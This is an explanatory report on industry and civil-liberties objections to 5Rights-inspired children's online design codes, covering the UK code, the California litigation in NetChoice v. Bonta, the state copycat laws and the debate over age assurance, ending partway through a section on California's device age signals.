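# Objections to the 5Rights Foundation's children's design codes from industry and free expression groups

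## What are the 5Rights design codes, and who objects to them?

A children's design code is a law or statutory code that sets standards for how companies build online services that under-18s are likely to use, and for how they handle children's data. The protections apply by default, so a child who opens an account starts with the private settings. The codes go back to the work of the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. Its founder, the film director Beeban Kidron, sits in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, where the first code began.

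The UK code came into force in 2020. California passed its own version in 2022, and Maryland, Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina have followed. NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, has sued over at least four of the five American laws. It argues mainly that the laws censor lawful speech, push services to check everyone's age and are too vague to obey. Some civil liberties groups and news organisations agree with some of these arguments.

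### The UK Children's Code

While Parliament was rewriting British data protection law in 2017 and 2018, Kidron proposed an amendment on children. It became part of the Data Protection Act 2018 and required the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, to write a code of practice for services that children are likely to use. The Commissioner produced the Age Appropriate Design Code, or UK Children's Code, and companies had until September 2021 to comply.

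The code has 15 standards. The first requires services to treat the best interests of the child, an idea from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, as a primary consideration in design. Services must also write an impact assessment that covers the risks their data practices pose to children and includes a plan to reduce them. They must set privacy high by default, keep location tracking and profiling off unless they have a compelling reason, collect only the data they need, and avoid "nudges" that lead children to give up privacy. They must either establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk or give everyone the children's protections. The remaining standards cover transparency, data sharing, harmful uses of data, parental controls, a service's own published rules, connected toys, and tools for reporting problems.

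The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the general data protection law behind the code, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and takes the code into account when it judges whether a company has complied. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so a company that departs from a standard can still try to persuade the ICO that it meets the law in some other way.

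The UK Children's Code drew objections too. When the ICO consulted on a draft in 2019, news publishers complained that it would push them to put age checks in front of their journalism. The much louder British argument of recent years is about the Online Safety Act 2023, a separate law that covers illegal and harmful content and is enforced by Ofcom rather than the ICO. Complaints about that Act do not automatically apply to the Code.

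5Rights also wrote the Children & AI Design Code, published in 2025. It sets out a process for companies that build or deploy AI systems likely to affect children, from the first decisions about a system's purpose to monitoring it in use. The code is voluntary guidance, and the American lawsuits are not about it.

### The California Act

5Rights took the UK model to California by sponsoring a 2022 bill, AB 2273, which passed unanimously. (In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes and promotes it.) In the 5Rights Foundation's *California Passes Landmark Child Data Protection Law, Setting Global Trend*, Kidron said the code "should now be recognised as a global standard".

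The case for the bill rested on a gap in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects only under-13s and binds a general-audience service only if the service actually knows that a user is a child. Legislative staff argued in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2273 (Wicks)* (2022) that this gave platforms a reason not to find out whether users were children. The California Act reverses that incentive by covering any for-profit business above certain size thresholds whose service is "likely to be accessed by children". It defines a child as anyone under 18. Whether a service meets the test depends on six indicators, including audience data, advertisements marketed to children, and design elements such as cartoons or games.

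The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) sets out the duties in full. The main ones are these:

- Complete an impact assessment before launching a new service, review it every two years, and plan how to reduce any risk before children get access.
- Estimate the age of child users with a certainty that fits the risk, or give all users the children's protections.
- Set privacy high by default, write terms that children can understand, and enforce the service's own published policies.
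- Show children an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is monitoring them.
- Do not use a child's data in ways the business knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.
- Do not profile children by default, gather data the service does not need, or reuse data for a new purpose, unless an exception applies. The exceptions generally turn on a compelling reason to think that the practice is in children's best interests.
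- Do not use "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, to get more data out of children or lead them into harm.

Much of this resembles the British text, but enforcement and rulemaking work differently. The state attorney general can sue for up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could therefore cost up to $250 million. The bill as introduced would have required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write detailed regulations with the help of an expert taskforce. The enacted version allows the attorney general to write regulations but does not require it. Broad phrases that a British regulator interprets through guidance and discussion therefore became statutory terms in California, with penalties for each affected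 child. American courts also test such terms against the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, which has no close equivalent in British law.

### The later state codes

Maryland followed with a law that took effect on 1 October 2024, with the first impact assessments due on 1 April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Maryland age assurance lawsuit shows NetChoice digging in on First Amendment*. NetChoice sued, and in November 2025 a federal judge let the suit proceed but left the law in effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland 'Kids Code'* (2025). This was a modest win for NetChoice, because in *NetChoice v. Brown* the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland considered only whether it had stated a plausible claim. The judge also compared the case with similar ones in thirteen other states. In July 2026 the same judge allowed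 NetChoice to add a claim that the law burdens trade between states, again without deciding whether the law is constitutional, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026).

Nebraska signed its code on 30 May 2025 and Vermont on 12 June. The law firm Wilson Sonsini remarked that the lawsuits in California and Maryland did not seem to have deterred legislators. Nebraska's law draws on both the British and Californian models, according to IAPP's *Nebraska, Vermont's Age Appropriate Design Codes look to bolster children's online safety*. It has applied since 1 January 2026, with enforcement from 1 July, according to Reed Smith's *Nebraska joins the Kids Code movement*. An amendment took effect later in July. Vermont's law is due to take effect at the beginning of 2027. On 24 November 2026, NetChoice sued to block it, chiefly over its age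 assurance rules.

South Carolina became the fifth state to enact a design code on 5 February 2026, and its law took effect the same day. The law has some of the harshest penalties, with triple damages and personal liability for officers and employees who commit "willful and wanton" violations (Wilson Sonsini, *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State to Enact Age-Appropriate*). It requires a public audit instead of the impact assessment that California required. NetChoice sued four days after the signing and asked on 9 March for an order blocking enforcement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act*. No court had granted one by June (Loeb & Loeb, *Children's Online Privacy 2026*, 2026).

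### The objectors

NetChoice leads the litigation. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, and several of them depend on the profiling and personalised recommendation that the codes restrict. On its page about the California case, NetChoice calls the law a "Speech Code". It also argues that the law conflicts with COPPA, regulates conduct outside California and takes decisions away from parents. In 2025 the district court found NetChoice unlikely to succeed on its claims about COPPA and interstate commerce, partly because neither side had argued them in enough detail.

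Three other business groups opposed the codes in the California legislature in 2026: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose membership overlaps with NetChoice's; TechNet, a lobby group led by technology executives; and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers generally. In a joint letter on that year's replacement bill, they complained that California had passed 23 online safety laws since 2022 and said companies needed them to be consistent. They also argued that platforms use personalisation to keep harmful material away from teenagers, so a default ban on profiling could expose teenagers to more of it. Legislators seem to have accepted some of this, since the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026) permits profiling that is necessary for a child's safety, privacy or education if the business has safeguards in place. CCIA (2026) also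 raised concerns about Vermont's draft rules in testimony that September.

The gaming platform Roblox, however, supported the 2022 bill and told legislators that it had already extended many of the UK code's protections to users worldwide.

The free expression groups have other interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which both campaign for civil liberties online, filed a joint brief in the latest California appeal with the Internet Archive and the Wikimedia Foundation. The last two are non-profits, and the California Act covers only for-profit businesses, so they are presumably concerned about the precedent and readers' access to the wider web. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed another brief, together with the New York Times, Hearst, Reuters, the Student Press Law Center and others. A lawyer from the Foundation for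 Individual Rights and Expression is on NetChoice's legal team. The American Civil Liberties Union, which often takes part in such cases, did not file in that appeal.

Digital rights groups are divided over design codes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has campaigned against surveillance for decades, sided with California in court. In April 2026 it also supported South Carolina, filing the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant* (2026). EPIC argues in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits* (2026) that NetChoice presents neutral rules about data and design as if they were limits on content. EFF and EPIC both want companies to collect less data about people, but they disagree about whether a design code achieves that or leads companies to collect more through age checks.

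### The case against the California Act

NetChoice sued in December 2022, before the California Act took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the case continues. To get one, a challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. California has not seriously contested the last three points, so the rulings so far are predictions about who will win, and no court has given a final judgment.

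What NetChoice must prove depends first on whether the law targets speech for its content. If a law singles out speech because of its topic or message, courts apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and it usually loses. Courts apply a less strict test to a law that affects speech without regard to content. This distinction is the reason for the long argument over whether a phrase like "likely to be accessed by children" is about content.

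NetChoice also brought a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid in general and not just as applied to particular companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws in Florida and Texas, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Under *Moody*, a court must first identify all the activities a law covers and the companies it applies to. It must then decide which applications of the law violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if these substantially outweigh the constitutional applications.

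The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, rejected NetChoice's challenge to the Act as a whole in its latest ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had built its case around companies that publish content. California pointed out that children might also use Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo, which have little to do with publishing, and NetChoice had not shown how the Act would work for such services. NetChoice had also made as-applied claims, but gave them only one sentence in its motion. The ruling means that NetChoice had not proved enough to block the whole Act, not that the Act is constitutional.

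| Date | Event in *NetChoice v. Bonta* |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | NetChoice files suit |
| 18 September 2023 | District court blocks the whole Act |
| 16 August 2024 | Ninth Circuit keeps the block on impact assessments, lifts most of the rest and sends the case back |
| 13 March 2025 | District court blocks the whole Act again |
| 12 March 2026 | Ninth Circuit keeps the block on the main data-use limits and the dark patterns ban, lifts it elsewhere and sends the case back |
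| 10 September 2026 | The replacement law, AB 2246, enters the statute book |

The March 2026 decision partly favored each side. NetChoice announced a major victory because five of the six provisions at issue stayed blocked. Reuters reported in *US appeals court voids most of injunction against California children's online safety* (2026) that the court "threw out most of an injunction". These descriptions are compatible because NetChoice was counting the provisions it had challenged individually, while the earlier order had covered the entire Act, including parts such as high-privacy defaults that NetChoice had not singled out. Businesses also lost the 90-day grace period for fixing violations through the litigation, because the first appeal ruling blocked it on the grounds that its wording depended on the impact assessments.

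The 2026 replacement law repeals the California Act and enacts a redrafted version without impact assessments. It doubles the maximum penalties to $5,000 and $15,000 per child and lets other public prosecutors sue alongside the attorney general. The sponsor this time was the advocacy group Children Now, not 5Rights. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) that California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, which would mean a start on 1 January 2027.

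The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the lawsuit as "ongoing" in June 2026, and NetChoice's timeline that summer listed nothing after the March ruling. Once the repeal takes effect, little of the old Act will be left to block, so NetChoice will probably have to amend its complaint or bring a new case to stop the replacement.

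## Do the codes restrict lawful speech, and are their terms too vague?

Critics argue that when companies face large penalties, a design code leads them to hide lawful material from children, and often from adults too. They also argue that companies cannot tell what the law forbids and will avoid anything that looks risky. In the California case, the appeal court has so far accepted the speech objection only against the impact assessments, and the vagueness objection against four rules on data and one on dark patterns.

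### The censorship argument

NetChoice's most successful speech argument was about the impact assessment. The California Act listed eight questions a business had to consider before launching a service children were likely to use. Some were about data and design, such as whether the service collected sensitive information or used autoplay and rewards to keep children online longer. Others were about what children might come across, including the first, which was whether the design could expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content".

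NetChoice argued that this would lead to censorship. To answer the question, a company would have to decide which lawful material could harm a child, record that opinion in a report the attorney general can demand, and make a timed plan to reduce the risk before children get access. If it left up something the state later considered harmful, it could have to pay a penalty for each affected child. Taking lawful material down usually carries no such risk, so the company would remove or hide anything doubtful. NetChoice said companies would have become "roving censors" and people of all ages would have lost access to protected speech.

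California replied that the assessments were about data, that companies' reports would stay confidential, and that the duty to reduce risk applied only to their "data management practices". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected this defence because the Act defined those practices partly through the questions about harmful content. At the hearing, the state's lawyer suggested that a company could measure the risk without deciding what was harmful. The judges answered with an example from the state's own argument, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and profiling then brings up more material on the subject. Some of that material might encourage an illness and some might help a reader to recover, so a company has to decide which is which before it can say whether the extra material is a risk.

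The court concluded that the duty probably violated the First Amendment in two ways. It compelled companies to speak, and the right to free speech includes a right to stay silent, even when only the government will read the answer. It also made companies act as censors for the state. The judges compared the duty with a Dallas law, considered by the Supreme Court in 1968, that made cinemas tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

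The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the duty failed because California had other options. The state could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters, taught families to use them, and relied on existing criminal law. It could also have asked for reports on data practices and product designs without mentioning content. The judges did not decide whether a shorter assessment, covering only sensitive data and features that prolong use, would be lawful, so the ruling is a serious problem for assessments like California's but not for every kind of impact assessment. The Act had never taken effect, so the court was judging its requirements rather than how companies had behaved.

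### The narrower position of the civil liberties groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supplied some of the court's best examples. In its brief in the 2024 appeal, it pointed out that material that might distress a child includes mental health resources, reporting on school shootings and war, and teenagers' own posts about a death in the family or a breakup. But the ACLU and EFF did not want NetChoice to win on every point, because part of NetChoice's case threatened privacy laws they support.

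In the first district court ruling, in 2023, the judge relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. She reasoned that limits on collecting and selling children's data regulate speech because they restrict the "availability and use" of information. On that reasoning, companies could bring a free speech challenge against almost any privacy law.

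EFF asked the Ninth Circuit to strike down the Act because of its age estimation rule and vague terms, but also to correct the judge's reasoning about privacy. It argued that the Act's privacy principles, without the censorship provisions and vague wording, could survive intermediate scrutiny, a less strict First Amendment test. EFF wants a federal law that gives everyone many of the protections California gave only to children, including limits on data collection and location tracking.

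The Ninth Circuit partly followed this route. It did not strike down the whole Act, and it found that most of the other challenged provisions "do not necessarily impact protected speech in all or even most applications". The ACLU of Northern California, in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, took this to mean that rules such as high-privacy defaults are likely constitutional. That goes somewhat further than the ruling, in which the judges said they could not tell from the evidence and sent the question back to the district court.

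### The reply that the codes regulate data and design

When California passed the Act, 5Rights called it a "landmark child data protection law". The state and its allies defended it in court on the same basis, arguing that a design code limits what companies may do with children's data and how they may build their products, but leaves them free to publish what they like. EPIC argued similarly and, according to its *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), urged the court to uphold the law.

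This reply is convincing for many of the rules. A requirement to switch location tracking off by default applies equally to a news app and a game, whatever they publish. The reply failed for the impact assessments because the drafters had included questions about harmful content. Without those questions, the state would have had a much better case.

It is harder to tell whether rules about design restrict speech. The 2024 ruling cited a brief by design scholars that listed possible dark patterns: infinite scroll on X, autoplay on YouTube and TikTok, and "streaks" on Snapchat, which reward users for messaging every day. The judges found it unclear whether features like these count as speech. A streak counter expresses very little, but an algorithm that chooses the next post is also a design feature, and the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody* that platforms make protected editorial choices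 when they select and arrange other people's posts.

Supporters can also point out that the original code, in the UK, operates under human rights law. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities, including the ICO, to respect the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The code takes its "best interests" standard from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which also protects children's right to seek and receive information. If the ICO pushed services to hide useful material from children, it would be neglecting part of the standard it was meant to apply.

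This is a reasonable answer to the claim that design codes are inherently censorship, but it does not help much in an American court. European human rights law allows restrictions on speech that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. Strict scrutiny is a harder test to meet, because the state must show that it could not have reached its goal by less restrictive means. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention, so California could not rely on it to give "best interests" a settled meaning.

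### The attack on the whole Act

After the 2024 ruling, NetChoice made the broader argument that the entire Act was content-based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. The Act covers services "likely to be accessed by children", and one indicator is whether a service has cartoons, games or celebrities that appeal to them. NetChoice argued that companies must therefore examine their content to find out whether the Act applies. The district court agreed in 2025.

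The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2026. It read the Act as covering any service that meets at least one of its six indicators. Two of them depend only on the audience: reliable evidence that a significant number of children routinely use the service, or company research showing that children make up a significant part of its audience. The judges described this as "data received by the business, not content the business publishes". A ride-sharing or ticketing company could be covered because of how many children use it, without anyone examining what it publishes.

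Other indicators, such as cartoons or advertisements marketed to children, may well require a company to review content. The court did not decide whether those indicators target speech, because NetChoice had not built the record that *Moody* requires. The judges accepted that perhaps few children use ride-sharing apps, but they had no evidence either way.

This standard is hard to meet. The judges acknowledged that listing every kind of service a law covers might be "unrealistic", but said that NetChoice had chosen this harder route instead of bringing a challenge on behalf of particular members. Federal district courts in Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Arkansas and Utah had accepted similar arguments from NetChoice and others against social media laws, but those laws generally singled out services by the kind of content or interaction they offered. California's law covers a much wider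 range of businesses, and that breadth, which companies often complain about, helped the state in this case.

### Why the court found the terms too vague

In its 2026 ruling, the court kept the block on four data-use rules and the dark patterns ban because it found their wording too vague. Courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly when a law may affect speech, since people who are unsure of the rules may keep quiet.

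The first data rule depended on the phrase "materially detrimental". California argued that the phrase had a plain meaning, roughly that a practice does meaningful harm to a child's health or happiness. Its examples included using data to connect a child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco or gambling. The judges regarded these as extreme cases. Sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were harder cases, and the Act did not explain when they became serious enough to count.

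The rule also referred to "a child", so a company had to consider the effect on any single user. The court made the same point about the dark patterns ban, saying that a business with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

California replied that companies were liable only for harm they knew about or had reason to know about. Such a limit can sometimes keep an unclear law from being too vague. For example, a seller can be guilty if they have reasonable cause to believe that a buyer will turn a medicine into illegal drugs, because the forbidden result is clear. Under the California Act, the forbidden result was itself unclear. A company might know that some children lose half an hour of sleep because of autoplay and still not know whether the law treats that as a material harm.

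The phrase "best interests of children" failed for a different reason. A company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. Personalised recommendations, for example, might help one isolated teenager find friends and keep another awake until three in the morning. California pointed out that judges already use the standard in custody cases. But a family judge applies it to one child, with detailed evidence about that child's life, and California's courts have said that fixed rules are inappropriate in those cases.

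The court objected to one phrase because it depended on any single child, and to the other because it covered all children at once. Both objections arose because neither phrase made clear which child companies should have in mind when they designed a product.

The court did not find that the five rules violated the First Amendment. The district court had rejected NetChoice's facial free speech challenge to them and blocked them individually only for vagueness. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* nevertheless described the blocked provisions as clear violations of the First Amendment and called what was left of the Act a "procedural zombie". The Act did lose some of its most important rules, but the ruling also lifted the block on limits to location tracking and on high-privacy defaults, which also matter.

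EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) gives a more accurate account of this part of the ruling. EPIC argued that California could remove the vague words and keep the substance of the rules. "Best interests" would be especially easy to remove, because in the blocked rules it appeared only in the exceptions. EPIC also noted that the Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina laws do not use the terms the court rejected, so NetChoice cannot easily use this part of the ruling against them. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, likewise treated the court's recent decisions as guidance for legislators. Johnson had filed a brief for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in support of the Act.

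### The 2026 redraft

California rewrote the rules within six months of the ruling. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the first draft, in April, replaced "materially detrimental" with significant mental suffering, distress or discrimination affecting an "average child". It also deleted the "best interests" exception to the profiling rule without adding another, which left a complete ban on profiling children by default.

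The enacted text, published by CalMatters, is different again:

| Subject | California Act of 2022 | 2026 replacement law |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required, including questions about harmful content | None |
| Harm to children | No data use that is "materially detrimental" to a child | Reasonable steps to prevent four listed kinds of harm |
| Profiling by default | Allowed with safeguards if the service needs it or it is in children's "best interests" | Allowed with safeguards if the service needs it or it is necessary to improve a child's safety, privacy or education |
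| Reusing data for a new purpose | Allowed if in children's "best interests" | Allowed for safety, security, auditing, system improvement and legal compliance |
| Dark patterns | Banned for obtaining extra data, weakening privacy or causing "materially detrimental" actions | Banned for obtaining extra data or weakening privacy |

The four listed harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The psychological harm must be foreseeable and affect "a reasonable child", a standard similar to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. This requirement answers the court's complaint about liability for one unusually sensitive user, and the word "severe" should exclude most hurt feelings and distraction. However, the replacement law covers everyone under 18 and does not specify whether the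 reasonable child is seven or seventeen. A court might resolve this by considering the ages of the children who use a service.

The replacement law also addresses the censorship argument. Its duty to prevent harm does not require companies to monitor or remove other people's content, restrict lawful speech, or rank posts in a particular way. These limits put the state in a much stronger position than it had with the impact assessments. They may not end the dispute, because a company could still worry that a prosecutor will blame a child's severe distress on material that its algorithm recommended. A new rule lets children cancel contracts that they or their parents made because of a service's "design feature", but the law does not define that term. The Senate committee warned in June that courts might still find provisions of the old or new law unconstitutional.

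In their joint letter on the April draft, the trade groups argued that "mental suffering" was vague and that the Ninth Circuit had recently found similar wording unconstitutional in a related context (TechNet, 2026). The March ruling on the California Act concerned different wording, but legislators removed the phrase anyway. They also let companies reuse data for safety, security, auditing and system improvement, in wording very close to the letter's.

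The groups' main practical objection was to the ban on profiling by default. They said it would remove protective filters, as well as personalisation that helps teenagers find school friends, sports teams and religious groups. The argument about filters was a serious problem for the April draft, but it applies much less to the final law, which has an exception for safety. Some filters may not need individual profiles either, since a platform can hide a category of posts from every account it knows belongs to a child. The argument about finding friends and groups is stronger, because the safety exception would not normally cover profiling for that purpose. A company would have to show that profiling was necessary for a feature the child was knowingly using, or let teenagers turn personalisation on themselves.

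The trade groups asked legislators to restore an exception like the one in the 2022 Act that allowed profiling in children's "best interests", even though NetChoice had just persuaded the Ninth Circuit that those words were too vague to enforce. CCIA had filed its own brief in that case.

Legislators rejected some of the letter's requests. The groups wanted the law to start no earlier than July 2027, but the law firm Orrick says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The groups also asked legislators to remove the attorney general's power to write regulations, because they preferred clear duties in the statute to a long process of interpretation. The final law keeps that power, which the attorney general could use to explain what counts as severe harm to a reasonable child.

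## Do the codes force services to check everyone's age?

A law that protects only children is hard to apply when a company doesn't know which of its users are children. The California Act gave businesses two options. They could "estimate the age of child users with a reasonable level of certainty", with more certainty required for riskier data practices, or they could "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". The UK Children's Code offers much the same choice.

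So neither code orders every company to check ages. Critics say that many companies will do it anyway, and that both adults and children will lose privacy as a result.

### The privacy objection

While the California bill was still before the legislature, the law professor Eric Goldman argued in *Will California Eliminate Anonymous Web Browsing?* that a website cannot identify children without assessing everyone else. Adults would therefore have to pass a check before they could browse, and companies would collect personal details or face scans they would rather not hold. Because nobody wants to prove their age on every visit, sites would tie the result to a lasting identity, which would end anonymous browsing. Goldman thought this would hurt LGBTQ people worried about exposure, pregnant women looking for information about abortion, and whistleblowers.

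The draft that Goldman criticised would have required businesses to "establish the age of consumers". The enacted law has milder wording, under which they estimate the age of child users, but a service still needs some information to distinguish a 17-year-old from an adult.

In *A.B. 2273* (2022), its letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, EFF warned of "surveillance requirements and content restrictions on a broader audience than intended" but did not mention age estimation. It later argued in court that companies would have a strong incentive to estimate every user's age, perhaps with a government ID or a face scan. EFF said many people would be reluctant to provide these for fear of identity theft, so the checks would burden their access to lawful speech.

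There is some evidence for these fears. FIPR (2026), a British think tank on information policy, noted that Facebook was criticized in 2018 for targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had provided to verify their accounts. Spain's data protection authority fined Yoti, a company that sells age checks, $1.1 million over its handling of biometric data, according to Open Rights Group's *Growing up Online ORG Consultation Response* (2026). Sugue (2026) reported in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* that US senators and representatives from both parties have questioned identity-verification companies after reports of a breach that exposed large numbers of identity documents. These cases involve identity and age checks in general, not checks made under a design code, but companies that chose to check ages could use the same firms and methods.

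### Would companies protect everyone instead?

Supporters of the codes point to the second option. A company that gives every user the children's protections does not need to know anyone's age, so the law does not force it to check. Adults would start with private settings and no location tracking, and could presumably change these settings.

EFF objects that the California Act guarantees these protections only to children, which gives companies a reason to find out which users are adults. A company that earns money by profiling adults would lose some of that money if it gave everyone the protections, and an age check may well be cheaper.

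Whether a service has to check ages probably depends on its business. A ticketing app that does little profiling could treat everyone as a child at almost no cost. A social network that sells targeted advertising would find this expensive. If so, age checks would be most common on the large platforms where people do much of their reading and talking, which is where EFF worries about them most.

Goldman also doubted that a company could be sure it had complied even if it applied the children's protections to all its users, because the draft's wording was so loose. California has since removed much of the wording that the courts found vague, so this objection is weaker against the 2026 replacement law.

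### How age checks work and how they go wrong

"Age assurance" methods range from typing in a birthday to scanning a passport, and they reveal very different amounts about a person.

| Method | What it uses | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth, or a tick in a box | Children enter a false date |
| Inference from account data | Activity the service has already recorded | It has little to go on with new accounts, and shared accounts mislead it |
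| Facial estimation | A photo or short video of the face | It misjudges people close to the age limit, and some groups more than others |
| Document check | An identity document, often with a photo to match | It shuts out people without documents, and children can borrow one |
| Device signal | An age bracket passed on by a phone or app store | It repeats any false age entered earlier, and shared devices confuse it |

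Self-declaration collects the least data and is the easiest to cheat. Ofcom research found that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 were using sites and apps with a minimum age of 13, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Inferring users' ages requires no new information from them, which makes it attractive for privacy. However, it works best for companies that have already collected a lot of data about their users. A service that follows a design code by collecting very little will have less data for estimating age.

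Facial age estimation requires users to show their face, though not to give their name. FIPR noted that age-detection systems have trouble with users just under or over the limit, for example at 17, and are generally less accurate for some groups, including disabled people and ethnic minorities. Document checks are more accurate but reveal far more about the user. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Online Age Verification Makes Sense — but Thoughtful Implementation Is Essential* supports age checks in principle, but warns that some systems are so flawed that they both let children through and shut out adults.

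Even a fairly accurate system can misjudge many adults. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its system misclassifies 5% of each group. It will treat 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children, so almost a third of the people it classes as children will be adults. In practice, most mistakes would involve people close to 18. The service could catch more 17-year-olds by treating anyone who looks under 21 as a child, but it would then misjudge more young adults.

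The harm from misjudging a user's age depends on how the service then treats them. Under a law that bans children from a site, an adult mistaken for a child is locked out until they prove their age. Under a design code, the same adult may only get stricter privacy settings and less personalisation, which is a much smaller harm unless the company decides to keep children out altogether.

### What 5Rights says about age checks

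5Rights accepts part of the privacy objection. Its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, wrote in the foreword to its report *Age Assurance as a spectrum* (2026) that "corporate age checking also carries the risk of further commercial exploitation". She also argued that companies have profited from "selective amnesia" about which users are children, and that new technical standards make it possible to do age assurance well.

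In *Growing up in the Online World*, its May 2026 response to a British government consultation, the 5Rights Foundation argues that companies should use age assurance only where the risk justifies it. It says they should collect the minimum data needed to establish an age or age range, avoid using it for anything else, and offer more than one method. They should also publish how often they wrongly admit children and how often they wrongly exclude people, and let users challenge mistakes.

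These safeguards are sensible, but 5Rights itself says Britain lacks some of them. It pointed out that the rules set no minimum accuracy and that users have no consistent way to contest a wrong decision. Critics can fairly say that companies are introducing the checks before the protections are ready.

5Rights also proposes going further than the existing design codes by keeping under-13s off all personalised services, including social media and AI chatbots, and enforcing the rule with "highly effective" age assurance. A social network could not then avoid age checks by giving everyone better privacy settings. It would have to stop personalising its service or find out which users were under 13, which in practice means assessing everyone's age.

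5Rights sided with the privacy groups on one question when it opposed age checks for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and can help children get around age limits. It did so partly because the checks could require more identity data and create new security risks. EFF makes much the same argument about age checks on other services.

In *The UK Is Doing the Hard Work of Protecting Children Online* (2025), Kidron criticised how Britain introduced age checks under the Online Safety Act, which requires them for some harmful content. She wrote that regulators had not put privacy "front and center of their efforts", and that this had given the Act's opponents a weakness to attack. But she rejected the claim that users must show a passport or driving licence. She wrote that a separate company can check a person's age, or one provider can confirm it to others without sharing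 anything else, and that many services already have a good idea of users' ages from their behaviour. She acknowledged that some providers had collected more than they needed, including gender and location, and said regulators should act against companies that use age checks to grab data.

### What the courts decided

In March 2025 the district court accepted the privacy objection. The judge found that estimating ages would require businesses to collect private information that users might not want to share, and she was not persuaded by California's argument that the rule protected children's privacy. She also thought the purpose of estimating ages was to decide what content suited each user, so the rule would restrict speech on every service it covered.

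The Ninth Circuit set this finding aside in March 2026, partly because the rule does not mention restricting content. The court also reasoned that a company can skip age estimation and still publish whatever it wants, as long as it gives everyone the children's privacy protections. It told the district court to consider how far this opt-out reduces any burden on speech.

The Ninth Circuit panel also found that the district court had wrongly assumed companies could comply only by gathering more data. The district court had not addressed California's evidence of acceptable methods that required no new data collection. In an earlier case about California's law on addictive social media feeds, another Ninth Circuit panel had observed that NetChoice's members "can verify users' age in the background without requiring user input".

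NetChoice relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages with government identification or transaction records. The Court upheld the law but recognised that the checks place an incidental burden on adults' right to see material that is obscene only for minors. NetChoice wanted the Ninth Circuit to treat California's rule as a similar burden on speech.

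The judges thought the Texas and California laws were too different. Texas requires proof of age before anyone can enter, while California asks for an age estimate but lets people see content without one. The judges also quoted the Supreme Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". *Paxton* therefore did little to help NetChoice, but it did not settle whether the California rule was lawful.

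The court left one argument open and sent it back to the lower court. The California Act linked how certain a company had to be about users' ages to the risks of its "data management practices". In the section on impact assessments, that phrase included questions about harmful content. If it has the same meaning in the age rule, a company might have to judge its content before deciding how carefully to estimate ages, and NetChoice would have a reasonable free speech argument. The replacement law has no impact assessments, so the argument would be harder to make against it.

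The Ninth Circuit found only that NetChoice had not proved that companies would decline the opt-out, or that background estimation is inaccurate or bad for privacy, so EFF's prediction about what large companies would do could still be right.

### California's device signals

California has created another way to find out a user's age. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, takes effect in 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask users for a birth date or age and sort them into age brackets. When someone downloads and launches an app, its developer must request a signal showing that person's bracket. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

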